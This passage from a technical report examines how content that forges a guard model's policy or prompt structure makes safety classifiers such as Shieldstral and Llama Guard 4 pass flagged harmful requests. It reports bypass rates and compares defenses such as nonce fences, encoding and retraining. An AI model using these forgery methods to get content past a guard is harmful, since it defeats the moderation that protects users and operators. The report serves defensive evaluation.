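An operator who fills in the placeholder puts untrusted text in the system message, where it has the same rank as the policy. The roles then no longer separate policy from content, although the code still appears to use them that way. Leaving the placeholder unfilled is safer, but the guard then receives an empty grading task before the real one. Neither company reports whether this affects its guard's verdicts.

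Operators can fix this by deleting the slot from the policy and keeping the content in the user message. They can check the fix automatically by building the prompts for two different posts and comparing the system messages, which should be identical apart from a nonce or trusted facts about the user.

### What each measure costs the operator

The table covers the main defenses. Most of the measured costs come from assistants.

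| Measure | What the operator has to do | Measured cost | Unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce fence | Introduce the fence in every policy | 2.7 microseconds per request on an assistant | Loss of accuracy on a guard |
| Base64 encoding | Explain the encoding in every policy | 1.31 times the total cost of a summarization task | Cost and loss of recall on a purpose-built guard |
| Separate roles | Keep all outside text out of the policy's message | None reported | Effect of moving the same policy between roles |
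| Nameless tokenization | Control the tokenizer | No loss on ordinary tasks | Effect on a guard |
| Segment-max training | Retrain the guard's weights | About 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card | Resistance under policies written later |
| Segment scan at run time | Maintain a list of labels | One extra pass through the guard per segment | Delay in a live service |

Software can add the sentences that explain how the content is fenced and encoded, so operators don't need to know these details. But part of the policy's format is then fixed. If an operator writes a complete prompt that includes its own description of where the content is, that description could contradict the real layout.

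A guard trained with boundary tokens depends more heavily on a fixed format, because it needs those tokens at run time. An operator who changes the template or installs a new version of the guard should repeat the training and the tests. The 17 minutes cover only the training, and rechecking accuracy, over-refusal and bypass rates could take much longer.

The effect of changing the policy after training is less clear. Segment-max training copies the original guard's scores, which depend on the policy in the prompt. Kanwat tested the trained Shieldstral on new attacks but reported no results under new policies. An operator who lets customers write rules would need a test with policies other than the one used in training.

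Operators who rent a guard model have fewer options. In Groq's samples, the operator sends the policy and content as text, and the service converts them to tokens. Operators can fence or encode the content, but they can't apply nameless tokenization or retrain the weights. They can only ask the host how it handles typed markers.

Delay can matter more than the overhead of any one defense. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as time- and compute-intensive, so in its own systems it uses smaller classifiers to decide what a similar internal model should examine. A small classifier without a policy in its input can't mistake a forged policy for the real one, but the guard never examines anything the classifier misses. OpenAI also sometimes runs the internal model in the background and intervenes later if the model finds a violation, so users may briefly see the content.

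Serving software can often save time by reusing its computation for opening text that many requests share. A nonce or a user's details near the top of the policy would prevent this reuse for everything after them, so they should go at the end. Nobody has published figures for the time saved on a guard model.

### How much the wording matters

How well forgery worked on Shieldstral didn't depend heavily on the wording of the policy, though Kanwat had predicted it would. Kanwat tested eight phrasings of the policy, each with a matching forged question. The forged task cleared 87% to 100% of the flagged requests, with a median of 99%.

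The phrasing had a much larger effect when there was no attack, with the guard flagging between 45 and 98 of the 100 requests depending on the phrasing. An operator should therefore choose the phrasing that makes the guard most accurate, and not expect the phrasing to stop forgeries.

In GuardRebind, Kanwat made a similar comparison on other guards, running six attack families under the default policy and two paraphrases of it. The bypass rate shifted by as much as 13.7 percentage points on ShieldGemma, but by no more than 6.8 on the other three guards tested (Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and Shieldstral). ShieldGemma flagged the fewest items of the four, so its rates are the least precise. There is no corresponding figure for gpt-oss-safeguard.

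These tests used standard harmful requests and general safety policies. They don't show how the wording would affect the guard's decisions under a narrow rule, such as a ban on refunds, where its predictions may be less certain to begin with.

### Whether a fixed taxonomy is safer

Operators could instead give up custom policies and use a guard with a fixed taxonomy, a list of harm categories chosen by the vendor. The prompt would then contain no operator-written policy for the content to override.

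Kanwat tried this on Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard from Meta. The guard flagged 29 of 30 AdvBench requests, but it passed all 29 as safe when they included a forgery of its own prompt structure. Claiming that the content was safe cleared none of them. A fixed taxonomy wasn't enough to stop the attack, but the reason the attack worked is uncertain. The forged delimiter may have broken the hosting provider's chat template, in which case the result is only weak evidence about how the guard determines which text to judge.

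The five guards in GuardRebind allow a broader comparison. For each guard, the table shows how many of the 52 attack families cleared more than half of the items the guard had flagged.

| Guard | Policy in Kanwat's test | Families above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | Operator's, in the user message | 36 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Operator's, in the system message | 16 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Fixed taxonomy | 44 |
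| ShieldGemma 2B | Fixed taxonomy | 25 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Fixed taxonomy | 8 |

The guards with fixed taxonomies had both the highest and the lowest counts. Qwen3Guard resisted most attack families because an attacker has to imitate nearly all of its prompt, not because its categories are fixed. The guards also differ in size and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of the taxonomy, but it suggests that the prompt format matters more than who wrote the policy.

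The division between fixed and custom policies isn't sharp either. Calvi and colleagues class ShieldGemma's policy as adjustable and Llama Guard 4's as not. *OwlSight* (2026), a study of monitors for AI reasoning, supplied its own criteria to both, using ShieldGemma's guideline slot and an extra category in Llama Guard 4's list. An operator who does this is again supplying a policy at runtime, so the same questions about who wrote it apply.

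Adding an operator's policy to a guard model as an extra category may not work well. When Hoover and colleagues added their policies to Llama Guard 3 this way, its F1 score on their benchmark was 13.1%, compared with 73.1% for the largest DynaGuard model and 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model.

A guard with a truly fixed taxonomy avoids two of the hard cases because the taxonomy has no place for customers' rules or quoted posts. An operator could use such a guard for serious harms and a second guard for house rules. An attacker would then have to get a seriously harmful post past both. This might be harder because the guards respond to different forgeries, but one post can contain several forgeries, and nobody has tested the combination.

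### Other guards that accept custom policies

Few developers of custom-policy guards report how well their models resist content that imitates the policy. The table compares where each guard's policy goes in the input and what the developers tested.

| Guard | How it receives the policy | Relevant tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | System message, separate from the content | Conflicts between roles, in chat settings |
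| Shieldstral | Text fields in the same message as the content | Unfamiliar policies; no injection test |
| DynaGuard | With a system prompt that asks for a check of the dialogue against the policy | Long and unusual policies; users who try to trick the assistant |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | One text prompt that also holds the content | Not compared here |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Optional input alongside the prompt, image and response | Custom policies, false positives and delay |

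Shieldstral's developers varied the wording of its policies and used seven families of formats for the documents in its training data, including bracketed and XML-style labels, so that the guard wouldn't depend on one convention. This variety may also have taught the guard to find structure in almost any label. That would fit its weakness to forged labels in all seven styles that Kanwat tried, but the explanation is untested.

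On Calvi and colleagues' own benchmark of unfamiliar policies, Shieldstral had an F1 score of 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard 94.1%. The difference is small given that Shieldstral has less than a sixth as many parameters and answers with a single token. But the benchmark contains no attacks on the guard, so it can't measure what an operator gains from gpt-oss-safeguard's separate roles.

In some dialogues in DynaGuard's benchmark, a user tries to trick an assistant into breaking a rule, and the guard has to decide whether the assistant broke it. The user is trying to manipulate the assistant, not the guard. A high score therefore shows that the guard can recognize a broken rule in such a dialogue, but not that it can resist a forged policy.

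Custom policies can put policy and content back into a single block of text, as NVIDIA's guards show. The *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* specifies one text prompt containing the user's prompt, the assistant's response and the safety policy. In NVIDIA's deployment template, the categories come first, then the user's input, then the output instructions. Only plain-text headings separate the user's input from the trusted text on either side.

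NVIDIA's newer *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) combines this custom-policy ability with image moderation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations of how well the guard follows custom policies, how often it flags harmless content and how much delay it adds. The training data include jailbreak cases, which could help the guard recognize attacks on an assistant. To learn whether the guard also resists attacks on its own policy, an operator could adapt Kanwat's public code to the guard's prompt format and run the test with the policies they plan to use.
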